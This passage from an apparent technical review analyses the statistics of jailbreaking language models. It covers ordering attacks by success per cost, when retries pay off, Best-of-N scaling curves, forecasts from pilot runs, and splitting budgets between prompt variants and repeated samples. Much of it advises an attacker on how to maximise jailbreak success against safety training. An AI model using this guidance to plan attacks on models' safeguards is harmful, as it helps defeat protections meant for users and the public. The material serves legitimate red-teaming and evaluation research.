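Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p_B × c_A − p_A × c_B. This is negative, so that A should go first, exactly when p_A/c_A is greater than p_B/c_B. Swapping the pair doesn't affect the rest of the list, because the attacks before the pair still come first and the attacker reaches those after it with probability (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) in either order. Any list that isn't in descending order of p/c contains at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the expected cost, so the list with the lowest expected cost must be in descending order.

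For example, a long automated search might have a 30% chance of success and cost 10, while a simple template might have an 8% chance and cost 1. The search is almost four times as likely to succeed, but its chance of success per unit cost (p/c) is 0.03, against 0.08 for the template. If the attacker runs the second attack only when the first fails, starting with the template costs 1 + 0.92 × 10 = 10.2 on average, and starting with the search costs 10 + 0.70 × 1 = 10.7.

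The rule comes from research on searching for hidden objects and is much older than language models. Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*, proved a version that ranks repeated looks and new places in one list. Suppose an object is in region i with probability pᵢ, and a look in the right region misses it with probability mᵢ. The nth look there finds it with probability pᵢ(1 − mᵢ)mᵢ^(n−1), which shrinks with every look. Black showed that the best policy takes looks in descending order of this probability divided by the cost of the look. A retry is another entry in the list, with a lower chance of success than the attempt before it. In the Beta example without preparation costs, all the first attempts at 10% come before any second attempt at 6.7%.

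Preparation costs complicate this list, because the attacker must make an expensive first attempt with a new attack before making cheaper ones. With a preparation cost of 4, the first attempt costs 5 and has a 10% chance of success, or 2% per unit of cost. The second costs 1 and has a 6.7% chance. An attacker who looked only one step ahead would undervalue the new attack. In *Optimal Detection Search* (1975), Kadane and Simon solved this kind of problem for searches in which some steps must precede others, by generalising the exchange argument from single steps to blocks of steps. For independent attacks, the searcher ranks each possible opening block by its chance of success divided by its expected cost, and begins with the best.

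In the example, a block of one attempt has a 10% chance of success and takes 5 units of effort, where one unit is the effort of a single attempt. That gives 2.0% per unit. A block of five has a 25.9% chance and takes 8.3 units on average, since the attacker stops after a success, which gives 3.1% per unit. A block of ten gives 2.9%. With no fixed budget and an unlimited supply of such attacks, the most efficient policy is to try each one up to five times before preparing another. This takes the equivalent of 32 attempts on average to reach a success, compared with 50 for an attacker who switches after every failure. Switching after five failures is best because a sixth attempt has a 2.9% chance of success, less than the 3.1% per unit from a new attack. If preparation took the equivalent of 12 attempts instead of four, the best limit would be ten tries.

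In *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma in the Theory of Discrete Search*, Kadane (1967) studied how to maximise the chance of finding an object within a fixed budget. Taking searches in order of probability per unit of cost is optimal if their costs add up to exactly the budget. Otherwise some money may be left over, and the searcher faces a knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a limit. Suppose an attacker with a budget of 10 can choose between one attack that costs 6 and succeeds 30% of the time, and two independent attacks that each cost 5 and succeed 22% of the time. The first has the higher ratio, but buying it leaves only 4 units, too little for either of the others. Buying the two cheaper attacks instead gives a 39% chance (1 − 0.78²) that at least one succeeds.

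When all searches cost the same, a whole-number budget leaves nothing over, and the simple order is optimal. (For independent attacks under a fixed budget, the exact ratio to use is −ln(1 − p)/c, because chances of failure multiply. For small p this is nearly the same as p/c.)

### Successes of different value

The p/c rule treats every success as equally valuable. A red teamer may care much more about finding a severe failure than a mild one. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved the more general problem, which economists now call Pandora's box. A searcher faces closed boxes with unknown rewards, pays a fee to open each one, and in the end keeps only the best reward found. Weitzman gives each box a reservation price z. This is the size of a guaranteed reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box first. If there is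 no delay, z is the solution of

c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

where c is the fee and x the unknown reward. The best policy is to open the box with the highest reservation price next and to stop once the best reward in hand exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Each price depends only on its own box. As *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) points out, the searcher can therefore fix the order in advance, and only the decision to stop depends on what the boxes contain.

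If a box holds a reward R with probability p and nothing otherwise, the equation becomes c = p(R − z), which gives

z = R − c/p

When every success has the same value R, the box with the lowest c/p, and so the highest p/c, has the highest z. The ordering rule for attacks is this special case.

When successes differ in value, it can be best to start with the option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. After accounting for interest, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. But if the company can try both, starting with omega has an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha, because the company can stop if omega succeeds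 and still try alpha if it fails. For the same reason, a red teamer may do better to start with an attack that rarely works but would expose something serious.

This result depends on the searcher being able to continue after the first choice. A company that could afford only one project should choose alpha. Weitzman warns that the rule can give the wrong order when the searcher can open only some of the boxes, and a tight attempt budget imposes that kind of limit.

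The rule also assumes independent rewards. If the contents of one box give information about others, Weitzman expected that opening it early would be better, other things being equal, but he saw no simple rule for how early. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) adapts the method by updating the probabilities after each box and recalculating the reservation prices. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) considers a searcher who learns about an option by sampling it, and shows that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of learning rules. This is closer to the situation of someone deciding whether to retry an attack with an unknown success rate.

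### Good reasons to retry

A run of plain failures is never a reason to retry an attack, whatever the attacker believes about its success rate, as long as that rate stays fixed. Let S(k) = E[q^k] be the chance that the first k attempts all fail, where q is the attack's unknown chance of failing on each attempt. After k failures, the next attempt succeeds with probability 1 − S(k+1)/S(k). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, S(k+1)² ≤ S(k) × S(k+2), so the ratio S(k+1)/S(k) never falls as k grows, and the chance of success never rises. An attacker who feels that an attack is "due" to work after repeated failures is committing the gambler's fallacy.

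Prior evidence is one such source. In a Beta belief, a + b acts roughly as a count of earlier attempts. An attacker who has seen an attack succeed in 20 of 200 attempts under similar conditions has a belief close to Beta(20, 180). Ten more failures lower the estimate only from 10% to 9.5%, because runs of ten failures are common at that success rate. Ten failures lower the estimate for an untried attack to 1.7%.

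Successes on other requests can count too. Each success raises a by one, so a single success moves Beta(0.2, 1.8) to Beta(1.2, 1.8) and the estimate from 10% to 40%. Nine failures would then bring the estimate back to 10%. These figures assume that the attack has the same success rate on both requests. If the target's defenses are much stricter on one topic than another, a success on the easier topic should raise the estimate less.

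Graded feedback helps because some failures are more promising than others. Suppose half of all attacks never work and half succeed 20% of the time, so a fresh attack has a 10% chance. Suppose also that working attacks produce a partial answer on 30% of attempts, and useless ones on only 5%. After one partial answer, the odds are six to one that the attack can work, and the next attempt has a 17% chance of success. After one flat refusal, the chance is 7%. If a fresh attack costs the same as a retry, the attacker should retry after the partial answer and switch after the refusal. How far to trust a partial answer depends on the judge, and on whether partial answers are in fact more common with attacks that later succeed.

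Finally, retrying can make sense when the alternatives take a lot of preparation or rarely succeed. For example, an attacker may have already used the best ideas, leaving attacks that succeed only 3% of the time on average. If the attacker's belief about a favourite attack's success rate is Beta(0.2, 1.8), and every earlier attempt has failed, the attack has a 3.3% chance on its fifth attempt and 2.9% on its sixth. The attacker should therefore try it up to five times before moving on to the weaker ones. Over a long series of requests, these estimates change as results come in, and bandit algorithms, which divide trials among options of unknown quality, make such choices automatically.

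### Attempts that are all the same

This analysis assumes that a second attempt can turn out differently from the first. It can't if the input stays the same and the target always answers the same input the same way. In that case, the last row of the belief table applies. The attack works either every time or never, so one failure shows that retrying won't help.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this fault in their own experiments. ("Depth" in the title refers to how an attack disguises a request, not to the number of attempts.) They gave 100 attempts per request to both Best-of-N and an attack that re-encodes each request by a fixed rule. When they first counted the distinct inputs, while preparing a larger run, they found that Best-of-N had sent 100 different inputs for each request, but the re-encoding attack had sent the same input 100 times. The target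 was running at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so its answers to that input could vary only through small numerical differences that arise when a server processes inputs in batches, and the 100 attempts were in effect one.

Each response was a real answer from the target, so reading the responses would not have exposed the problem. The success rates per attempt were still valid, but the success rates within 100 attempts were wrong. Zhang and colleagues calculated the rates within 100 attempts with a formula that gives the chance that N responses, picked at random from those stored, include at least one success. The formula is correct however the responses were produced, but it describes an attacker's chances only if the stored responses come from genuinely different attempts.

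Zhang and colleagues checked all 95 of their sets of Best-of-N results and found the fault wherever the attack used a fixed rule. It affected 6 of the 18 sets in the current round and the corresponding sets in three earlier rounds. They raised the target's temperature to 1 for both attacks, to keep the comparison fair, and reran the whole round.

They recommend a simple test for anyone who reports results over many attempts. Count the distinct responses to each request, take the median over all requests, and divide by the number of attempts:

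response diversity = (median number of distinct responses per request) ÷ N

A value near 1 means that almost every response was different. With 100 attempts, a value of 0.01 means that at least half of the requests got the same response every time. After the repair, the main experiments had values between 0.97 and 1.00.

Zhang and colleagues advise treating a low value as a warning rather than proof of an error. A filter that gives the same fixed refusal to 100 different blocked inputs also produces a low value, as does a target that always refuses in nearly the same words. A high value can mislead too, because a target that words the same refusal in a hundred different ways would score close to 1, even though retrying would be just as useless.

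## How success grows over hundreds or thousands of attempts

Even when attempts are independent, an attack's success rate over a set of requests rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The attack succeeds on the easy requests early, so almost all later attempts go to hard ones. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 requests, and an attack succeeds with probability p = 0.2 per attempt on half of them and p = 0.001 on the other half.

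| Attempts per request | Success on easy requests (p = 0.2) | Success on hard requests (p = 0.001) | Success on all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.0% | 45% |
| 20 | 99% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 95% | 98% |

The overall rate rises by only four points between 20 and 100 attempts. A tester who stopped at 100 might conclude that the attack levels off at about 55%, but 1,000 attempts would bring the rate to 82%. Of the requests that have not succeeded after 20 attempts, 99% are hard ones, which the last column alone does not show. If the attacker stops at the first success and allows up to 100 attempts, an easy request uses five attempts on average and a hard one uses 95.

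Extrapolating from the average chance on a single attempt, 10%, overestimates success within 20 attempts, giving 88% instead of 50%.

### Best-of-N over 10,000 attempts

In December 2024 Hughes and colleagues measured such curves for Best-of-N over up to 10,000 attempts per request. They took 159 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, made new random character-level changes for every attempt, and sampled the targets at temperature 1. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the researchers read every response it flagged as a success.

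After 10,000 attempts, the attack had succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sending each request once without changes succeeded on 0.6% of the requests, while trying 100 altered versions of each succeeded on 41%. On the Claude and GPT models, 53 to 71% of the successes came within the first 100 attempts, which is 1% of the total. On the Gemini models, only 22 to 30% came that early. With 500 attempts, randomly altered requests had 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of plain repeats, depending on the model.

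Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula, a power law, fitted most of the curves well:

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

Here, log means the natural logarithm. Plotted against N with logarithmic scales on both axes, −log(ASR) is a straight line with slope −b. The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at N = 100 and 78% at N = 10,000, correspond to a ≈ 3.2 and b ≈ 0.28. With those values, every tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR) by 1.9, so the success rate would be about 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000. Reaching 95% would take around three million attempts. Many of the models had similar values of b, but a varied widely.

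To test how far the straight line could be extended, the researchers fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the success rate at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts missed by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were accurate for targets that ended with low success rates and consistently too low for targets that ended with high ones. GPT-4o's curve also bent slightly away from the line, towards faster growth.

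All of these targets date from 2024. Best-of-N was much less effective against newer ones in the tests by He and colleagues, but those tests used only 20 calls per request, so they don't measure the effect of thousands of attempts.

### How a power law can come from exponentials

The power law is puzzling at first because the chance that all k attempts at a single request fail, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, faster than any power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) checked this with the Best-of-N data and found that the failure rate on each individual request fell exponentially, and only the average over requests followed a power law.

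Their explanation is the mixture of difficulties. Let f(p) be the density of requests whose chance of success is p. The average failure rate after k attempts is then the integral of (1 − p)^k × f(p), and for small p the first factor is close to e^(−kp). Suppose that near zero the density behaves like C × p^(b−1), so that there are always some requests with an even smaller chance. For large k the integral becomes

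1 − ASR@k ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is fixed. Put less formally, the requests that survive k attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/k. With b = 0.28, the share of requests below such a threshold roughly halves each time the threshold falls tenfold. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore removes about half of the remaining failures. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows a power law, the density near zero must have this form.

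The theory describes the failure rate, 1 − ASR, while Hughes and colleagues fitted −log(ASR). The two are nearly equal when the success rate is high (0.100 and 0.105 at an ASR of 90%) but not when it is low (0.59 and 0.89 at 41%), so the early part of a measured curve gives a poor estimate of the exponent.

The same reasoning explains an exception, Llama 3 8B, on which success rose faster than a power law. Every request succeeded within the budget, so no increasingly hard requests remained to slow the rise in average success.

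It is less clear why benchmarks contain the mixture of difficulties that produces a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that designers deliberately include a spread of difficulties, and that researchers are more likely to pay attention to a neat pattern like a power law. If they are right about the designers, the exponent reflects the benchmark as much as the target, and an attacker with a different list of requests can't assume the same exponent will apply.

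### Forecasting from 100 attempts

A tester could forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts by running a pilot of 100 attempts per request, estimating p for each request as its share of successes, and applying 1 − (1 − p)^1,000. This forecast can be too low because any request with no successes in the pilot gets an estimate of zero. In the two-group example, about 45 of the 50 hard requests would have no successes in the pilot, so the forecast would be about 55%, when the true figure is 82%.

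Extending a straight line has problems of its own. According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), the points on a success curve violate the assumptions of ordinary regression because they all come from the same attempts and some are much more precise than others. A short pilot may also show only a temporary slope. For example, suppose the failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 100% at one attempt to 17% at ten, and a straight line through those two points on log-log axes would predict 0.5% at 1,000 attempts. The actual value is 5%, because the second term starts small but falls much more slowly. In tests on harmful requests, mathematics and programming problems, fitting a line sometimes produced forecasts above 100%.

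SABER, the method that Feng and colleagues proposed in January 2026, instead fits their Beta distribution of differences between requests, here with parameters α and β, by finding the values that make the pilot's counts of successes most likely. A request that failed 100 times then counts as evidence of a low p, not of p = 0. For large N, the Beta distribution gives a power law with exponent α:

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

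The most accurate version of SABER starts from the success rate that the pilot of n attempts actually reached:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

If 57% of requests in the pilot have succeeded after 100 attempts and the fitted α is 0.2, the share that have not succeeded is multiplied by 0.1^0.2 ≈ 0.63 over the next 900 attempts, falling from 43% to about 27%. The forecast success rate at 1,000 attempts is therefore 73%.

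Feng and colleagues tested SABER with three attacks, two targets (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, SABER forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the request-by-request estimate. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by one of the judges, the true rate was 92.6%, SABER's forecast was 89.4% and the request-by-request estimate was 77.2%. Halving the set to 80 requests raised SABER's average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised the error to 2.9.

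Inverting the formula gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target success rate. From a pilot of 200 attempts per request, the researchers estimated that random changes would need 466 attempts to succeed on 95% of the requests with Llama 3.1 8B; the true number was 484. The true values in the two other examples they report were 320 and 223, so these tests went little further than the pilots.

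A pilot can give some requests more attempts than others. Kazdan and colleagues give each new attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. For a simple estimator, they show that the ideal number of attempts on a request is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1), where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and k is the number of attempts to forecast. That expression peaks at p = 1/(2k). To forecast 1,000 attempts, the most informative requests are those with about a 1-in-2,000 chance of success per attempt, and further tests of a request that succeeds a fifth of the time add almost no information. On artificial data, this strategy helped most when there were a few very hard requests among many easy ones. On real data, the researchers could not separate its benefit from that of the better fit.

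### Does the exponent stay constant?

In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Marco Biroli argues that Best-of-N does not follow a power law. His model gives each request a barrier E = −ln p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The barrier is 1.6 for p = 0.2 and 6.9 for p = 0.001. The model assumes that barriers are normally distributed across requests, which makes p log-normal.

The difference from SABER is how quickly very hard requests become scarce. After N attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with E above ln N, so each tenfold increase in attempts raises this threshold by 2.3. Under a Beta distribution, each tenfold increase eventually removes the same fraction of the remaining requests, which is why the exponent is constant. Under a normal distribution, each increase removes a larger fraction than the one before, so the exponent keeps growing.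 If the barriers have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the exponent at large N grows roughly as (ln N − μ)/σ².

Biroli attacked two open Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 400 requests. He fitted the curves on 100 random variants of each request and compared them with a separate run of 10,000 variants. His full model also covers repeated responses to one variant. On the smaller model, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two variants to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 variants. Making ten times as many attempts removes a fifth of the remaining failures at an exponent of 0.1 and 99% of them at an exponent of 2.

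He compared forecasts using the base-10 logarithm of the share of requests that survive. Beyond the 100 variants used for fitting, the log-normal model was off by an average of 0.09 (a factor of about 1.2) on both targets. The Beta fit was off by an average of 0.22 (a factor of about 1.7) on the smaller target and 0.29 (about 1.9) on the larger. The main judge accepted many harmless answers, but the log-normal model also forecast better than the Beta fit under a stricter judge and, with stricter labels, on requests left out of the fit.

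The top of the reported range is weaker evidence than the rest. Beyond about 300 variants, the survival rate on the smaller model is under 0.001, which is equivalent to less than half a request out of 400. The larger model's results are stronger evidence because no single request accounted for most of its survival rate until after 5,000 variants, but its exponent rose steadily, from 0.33 at 30 variants to 0.89 at 3,000.

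Earlier results also suggest this. If the exponent rises with N, a forecast that holds it constant should be too low, and Hughes and colleagues saw this error on targets with high final rates. Of the twelve SABER forecasts for 1,000 attempts, nine were below the true value and two were above it.

The dispute matters little to someone choosing between attacks. If the model refuses 2% of requests through every attempt, a forecast that doubles that share gives a success rate of 96% instead of 98%. The dispute matters more to a developer who wants to know how long the model will keep refusing those last few requests.

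Biroli collected 300 responses to each of the 100 variants, or 30,000 per request, to forecast a run of 10,000. That is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but the comparison does not show whether a small pilot is enough for the log-normal model, or which method does better with the 100 responses per request that SABER used.

### Exponential growth, or a short list of requests

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a different departure from the power law. They sampled repeated responses from Llama and OLMo models, with and without an optimised string of text added to the request. Without the string, the failure rate fell slowly, as a power of the number of samples k. With it, the failure rate acquired an exponential factor:

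1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

Here μ describes the safest requests rather than an average barrier, and e^(−μ) is the highest chance of a safe response that any request can have. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If the added text gives even the safest request some minimum chance of failing, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. With μ = 0.001, the factor is still 0.90 at 100 samples, so a tester who stopped there would hardly notice it, but it falls to 0.37 at 1,000 and below 0.0001 at 10,000. Halder and colleagues saw the exponential effect clearly in the small model Llama 3.2 3B, while a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to a power law even with the added text.

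Biroli offers a more mundane explanation. Any benchmark has a finite number of requests, so one of them is the hardest. Once attacks have succeeded on all the others, the average failure rate is that request's failure rate divided by the number of requests, and it falls exponentially whatever the wider distribution looks like. In the two-group example, the failure rate is likewise 0.5 × 0.999^k once attacks have succeeded on the easy half.

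He tested this by drawing random subsets of his 400 requests. Each subset's curve followed the general one until its hardest request dominated, which happened later for larger subsets. A fixed minimum chance of failure would have made all the curves bend at about the same point.

The test supports his explanation for random variants but leaves the question open for optimised text, which he did not use and his model doesn't cover. Such text could well raise the minimum. Repeating the experiment by Halder and colleagues with larger and larger sets of requests would help to decide, since a real minimum would keep the bend in the same place. The cause doesn't matter for a forecast about one fixed benchmark, because the curve bends either way. It matters more to an attacker with their own requests, because a bend caused by a short list gives no information about harder requests that the list leaves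 out.

### Where a pilot's forecast breaks

On the evidence so far, a pilot of 100 attempts per request is enough to forecast the success rate at about 1,000 attempts, provided that the attack, target, judge and kind of request stay the same. It is much less informative about any particular request. A request with p = 0.001 has a 90% chance of failing all 100 attempts, in which case its results look the same as those of a request that a filter always blocks. Over 10,000 attempts, it would almost certainly succeed at least once, while the blocked request would still fail every time. If a filter always blocks a tenth of the requests, the true success rate can never exceed 90%, but a fitted Beta distribution always predicts that it will approach 100% as attempts increase.

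The forecasts also assume that attempts are independent and have a fixed chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that adapt to earlier responses. They recorded 10,000 attempts per request, so they could not check success rates below about 1 in 10,000.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in testing

Developers often also need to know whether any of the millions of different inputs that users will send, perhaps only once each, will produce a dangerous response that never appeared in testing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how to predict this from a small test. For each input, they estimated the elicitation probability, which is the chance that one response to it shows the dangerous behaviour. Most of the risk comes from the few inputs with the highest probabilities, whereas the long-run curve in a Best-of-N forecast depends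 on the requests that are hardest to break.

Their method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and keeps the ten highest scores in the test. It then plots the logarithm of the share of inputs that reach each score against the score, fits a straight line, and reads off the score that one input in 10,000 or 100,000 should reach. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, justifies the straight line because it shows that the upper tails of many distributions become straight on such a plot.

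To test it, the researchers had a model write 100,000 inputs asking about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 inputs to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 inputs to 90,000. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses were very large.

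Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation for anyone who can read the model's token probabilities. Someone who sees only responses has to sample many of them to estimate it. A smaller experiment did this, sampling 100 to 500 responses per input from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when some input would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

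A large set of inputs can be dangerous even if each one rarely works. If 100,000 inputs each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide how to spend a red-teaming budget. A red teamer looking for the single most effective input could have either Claude 3.5 Haiku write n inputs or the better Claude 3.5 Sonnet write fewer, with Sonnet costing 10 to 100 times as much per input. Forecasts from a pilot with both models identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A pilot can therefore help an attacker avoid a badly wrong choice, but it helps little when the options are close.

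All of this assumes that later inputs resemble the tested ones. That assumption fails when attackers change their inputs after seeing the responses, or when users find new applications for a model. The line is also based on only ten points, so a different test sample can move it considerably.

Later work tries to measure rare behaviour more directly. If a response has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being harmful, 500 ordinary samples will contain no harmful response 95% of the time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate probabilities that small from 500 samples. The researchers alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) extends rare-event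 estimation to models that a tester can query but not inspect. Its method, RARETRAP, estimates how often inputs from a specified distribution make a model consume extreme amounts of resources. The researchers applied it to ten open models and two frontier models.

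## Dividing a budget between new prompts, improved prompts and repeated samples

Even if Best-of-N counts as one attack at a depth of N, the attacker must still choose how to use each attempt. After a refusal, the attacker can draw a new variant of the request, for example by randomly altering its letters again, improve the current prompt using feedback or gradients, or resend it unchanged in the hope of a different answer. If a repeat and a new variant use the same amount of the budget, and new variants are as good on average, then by Jensen's inequality spreading the attempts across new variants never does worse. But the amounts often differ, because a repeat needs no preparation and can reuse computation, while a single improvement can take as much computation as hundreds of responses.

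### N variants with M responses each

Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* gives a formula for dividing a budget between new variants and repeats. Suppose the attacker makes N variants of a request and samples M responses to each. If a variant succeeds with probability p per response, averaging (1 − p)^M over all the variants that the alterations could produce gives Q(M), the chance that a random variant fails every time. All N variants then fail with probability Q(M)^N, and

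ASR@(N, M) = average over requests of [1 − Q(M)^N]

When M × p is far below 1 for every variant, doubling M helps about as much as doubling N. In that case, (1 − p)^M is close to 1 − M × p, so Q(M) is close to 1 − M × p̄, where p̄ is the average of p over variants, and Q(M)^N is close to e^(−N × M × p̄). This depends only on the product of N and M, so ten variants with four responses each should do about as well as 40 variants with one response each.

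The approximation breaks down first for the best variants. In Biroli's model, at temperature T,

p = e^(−α) × e^(−η/T)

where α is a resistance that all variants of a request share, and η is an extra barrier that differs from variant to variant and is never negative. Even the luckiest variant, with η = 0, succeeds with probability e^(−α) at most, so it needs about e^α responses on average to produce a success. When M approaches that level, the good variants have mostly succeeded already, and further responses go to variants that rarely work. For a typical request to the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Biroli's fitted values give the following chances of success with 40 responses: 86% from 40 variants with one response each, 82% from ten with four each, and 65% from two with twenty each.

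The returns to M fade at roughly e^(μ_α), where μ_α is the average of α over requests. This value is about 2 for Llama 3.1 8B, 6 for Qwen2.5 3B, 9 for Qwen2.5 7B, and 15 for Gemma 2 9B. Biroli adjusted the strength of the alterations for each model, and the average success rate per attempt for the median request was similar on Llama and Gemma, at about 6% and 5%. However, success rates differ more between variants on Llama. A typical request there has a few variants that work more than half the time and many that hardly ever work, so one or two refusals are a good reason to try another variant. On Gemma, no variant of a typical request succeeds more than about 7% of the time, but many come close to that. A refusal is therefore only weak evidence against a variant, and for a dozen responses or so, repeating it is nearly as good as trying a new one.

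With five fitted numbers for a whole model, the formula describes the measured results fairly well, with an average error of 3.6 percentage points over all combinations of up to 100 variants and 100 responses. Most of these tests added noise to the target's internal representation of the input, which requires white-box access, but a smaller test with character-level changes gave results of the same form.

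### What a new variant costs

If a new variant uses no more of the budget than another response, the best choice is M = 1. This follows from Jensen's inequality, Q(M) ≥ Q(1)^M, so it doesn't depend on Biroli's model. The result applies to anyone who measures the budget in target calls, or whose provider charges for the full input on every call.

Someone who pays for computation faces different prices, because a repeat reuses the work of processing the input. Let r be the cost of processing a new variant, measured in responses. N variants with M responses each then cost N × (r + M). A budget of C pays for C/(r + M) variants, which all fail with probability Q(M)^(C/(r + M)). The attacker should therefore choose the M that maximises

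−ln Q(M) ÷ (r + M)

For the typical Qwen request, Biroli calculates that repeats become worthwhile once r exceeds about 0.05. The best M is 2.6 at r = 0.4, 4.3 at r = 1, 6.2 at r = 2 and 9.1 at r = 4. The table applies the same fitted values to a budget worth 50 responses.

| Cost of a new variant (r) | One response per variant | A few responses per variant | All responses to one variant |
|---|---|---|---|
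| 0 | 50 variants: 92% | 10 variants, 5 each: 87% | 50 responses: 56% |
| 1 | 25 variants: 71% | 10 variants, 4 each: 82% | 49 responses: 56% |
| 4 | 10 variants: 39% | 5 variants, 6 each: 69% | 46 responses: 55% |

Repeating each variant a few times does little harm when new variants are free, but sampling each variant only once does a great deal of harm when they are expensive. At r = 4, ten variants with one response each do worse than a single variant with 46 responses.

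The cost of grading favours new variants again, because every response must be graded whether or not its prompt is new. Hughes and colleagues found that grading made up 95% of the cost of Best-of-N on their cheapest targets. Suppose that grading makes up 95% of the cost of a single attempt, and that the rest is split equally between processing a new variant and generating a response. A graded response then costs 39 times as much as processing a new variant, so r falls below 0.03 and M = 1 is best again for the Qwen request.

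The level e^(μ_α) depends on how the attacker alters the prompt and on what counts as a success, so it can't be looked up for a given target. On the smaller Qwen model, it fell from about 150 with the weakest noise to about 4 with the strongest. When Biroli had a stricter judge grade the same responses, the level rose from 6 to about 110, because even the best variants then rarely succeeded. The stricter figure may be more accurate for an attacker who wants harmful answers. In a blind check by hand, only 14% of the responses flagged by the lenient judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter one, although the stricter judge also missed many harmful responses. In all these cases, it still makes sense to sample one response per variant when new variants are free, and otherwise to repeat each variant up to roughly the level at which good ones would have succeeded. An attacker has to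 estimate that level in a pilot with their own alterations and judge.

### Plain repeats compared with Best-of-N

Before Biroli's work, Hughes and colleagues had tested the two ends of this range. For each of 159 requests, they compared sending the unaltered request 500 times (N = 1, M = 500) with sending 500 altered versions once each (N = 500, M = 1).

The altered versions succeeded on about 24% of requests with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 57% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66% with GPT-4o. Plain repeats succeeded on roughly 7%, 3% and 19% respectively, based on the multiples the researchers report. Their text seems to swap the Claude and GPT-4o results, which appear the other way round in their cost figures. When the requests were images, 500 plain repeats produced no successes on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

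The contrast was sharper at temperature 0, where repeating a request unchanged gained almost nothing on any model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Randomly altered requests kept most of their effectiveness. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the success rate after 10,000 variants by 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus, but by 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Random alterations add their own variation, so they depend less on the target's sampling.

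These results agree with the case for M = 1, but the comparison doesn't separate two possible effects of altering a request, which are raising its average chance of success and spreading the attempts over different inputs. Biroli's tests suggest that altering a request can do both. On the smaller Qwen model, stronger noise raised the median request's success rate from 0.1% to about 4.5% per attempt. A fairer test of repetition alone would repeat one randomly altered version. The experiment also didn't test intermediate splits, such as 125 variants with four responses each, where Biroli's formula predicts a much smaller loss.

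Repeating a variant makes more sense once it has succeeded. Hughes and colleagues found that successful variants worked again only about 20% of the time overall, but for text inputs at temperature 1 the rate was 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 24% on GPT-4o and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. On most requests, a new variant is far less likely to succeed than that. Repeating the variant that worked is therefore useful to an attacker who wants a fuller or better answer to the same request, though not to one who needs only a single success.

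### Optimisation steps and samples under one limit

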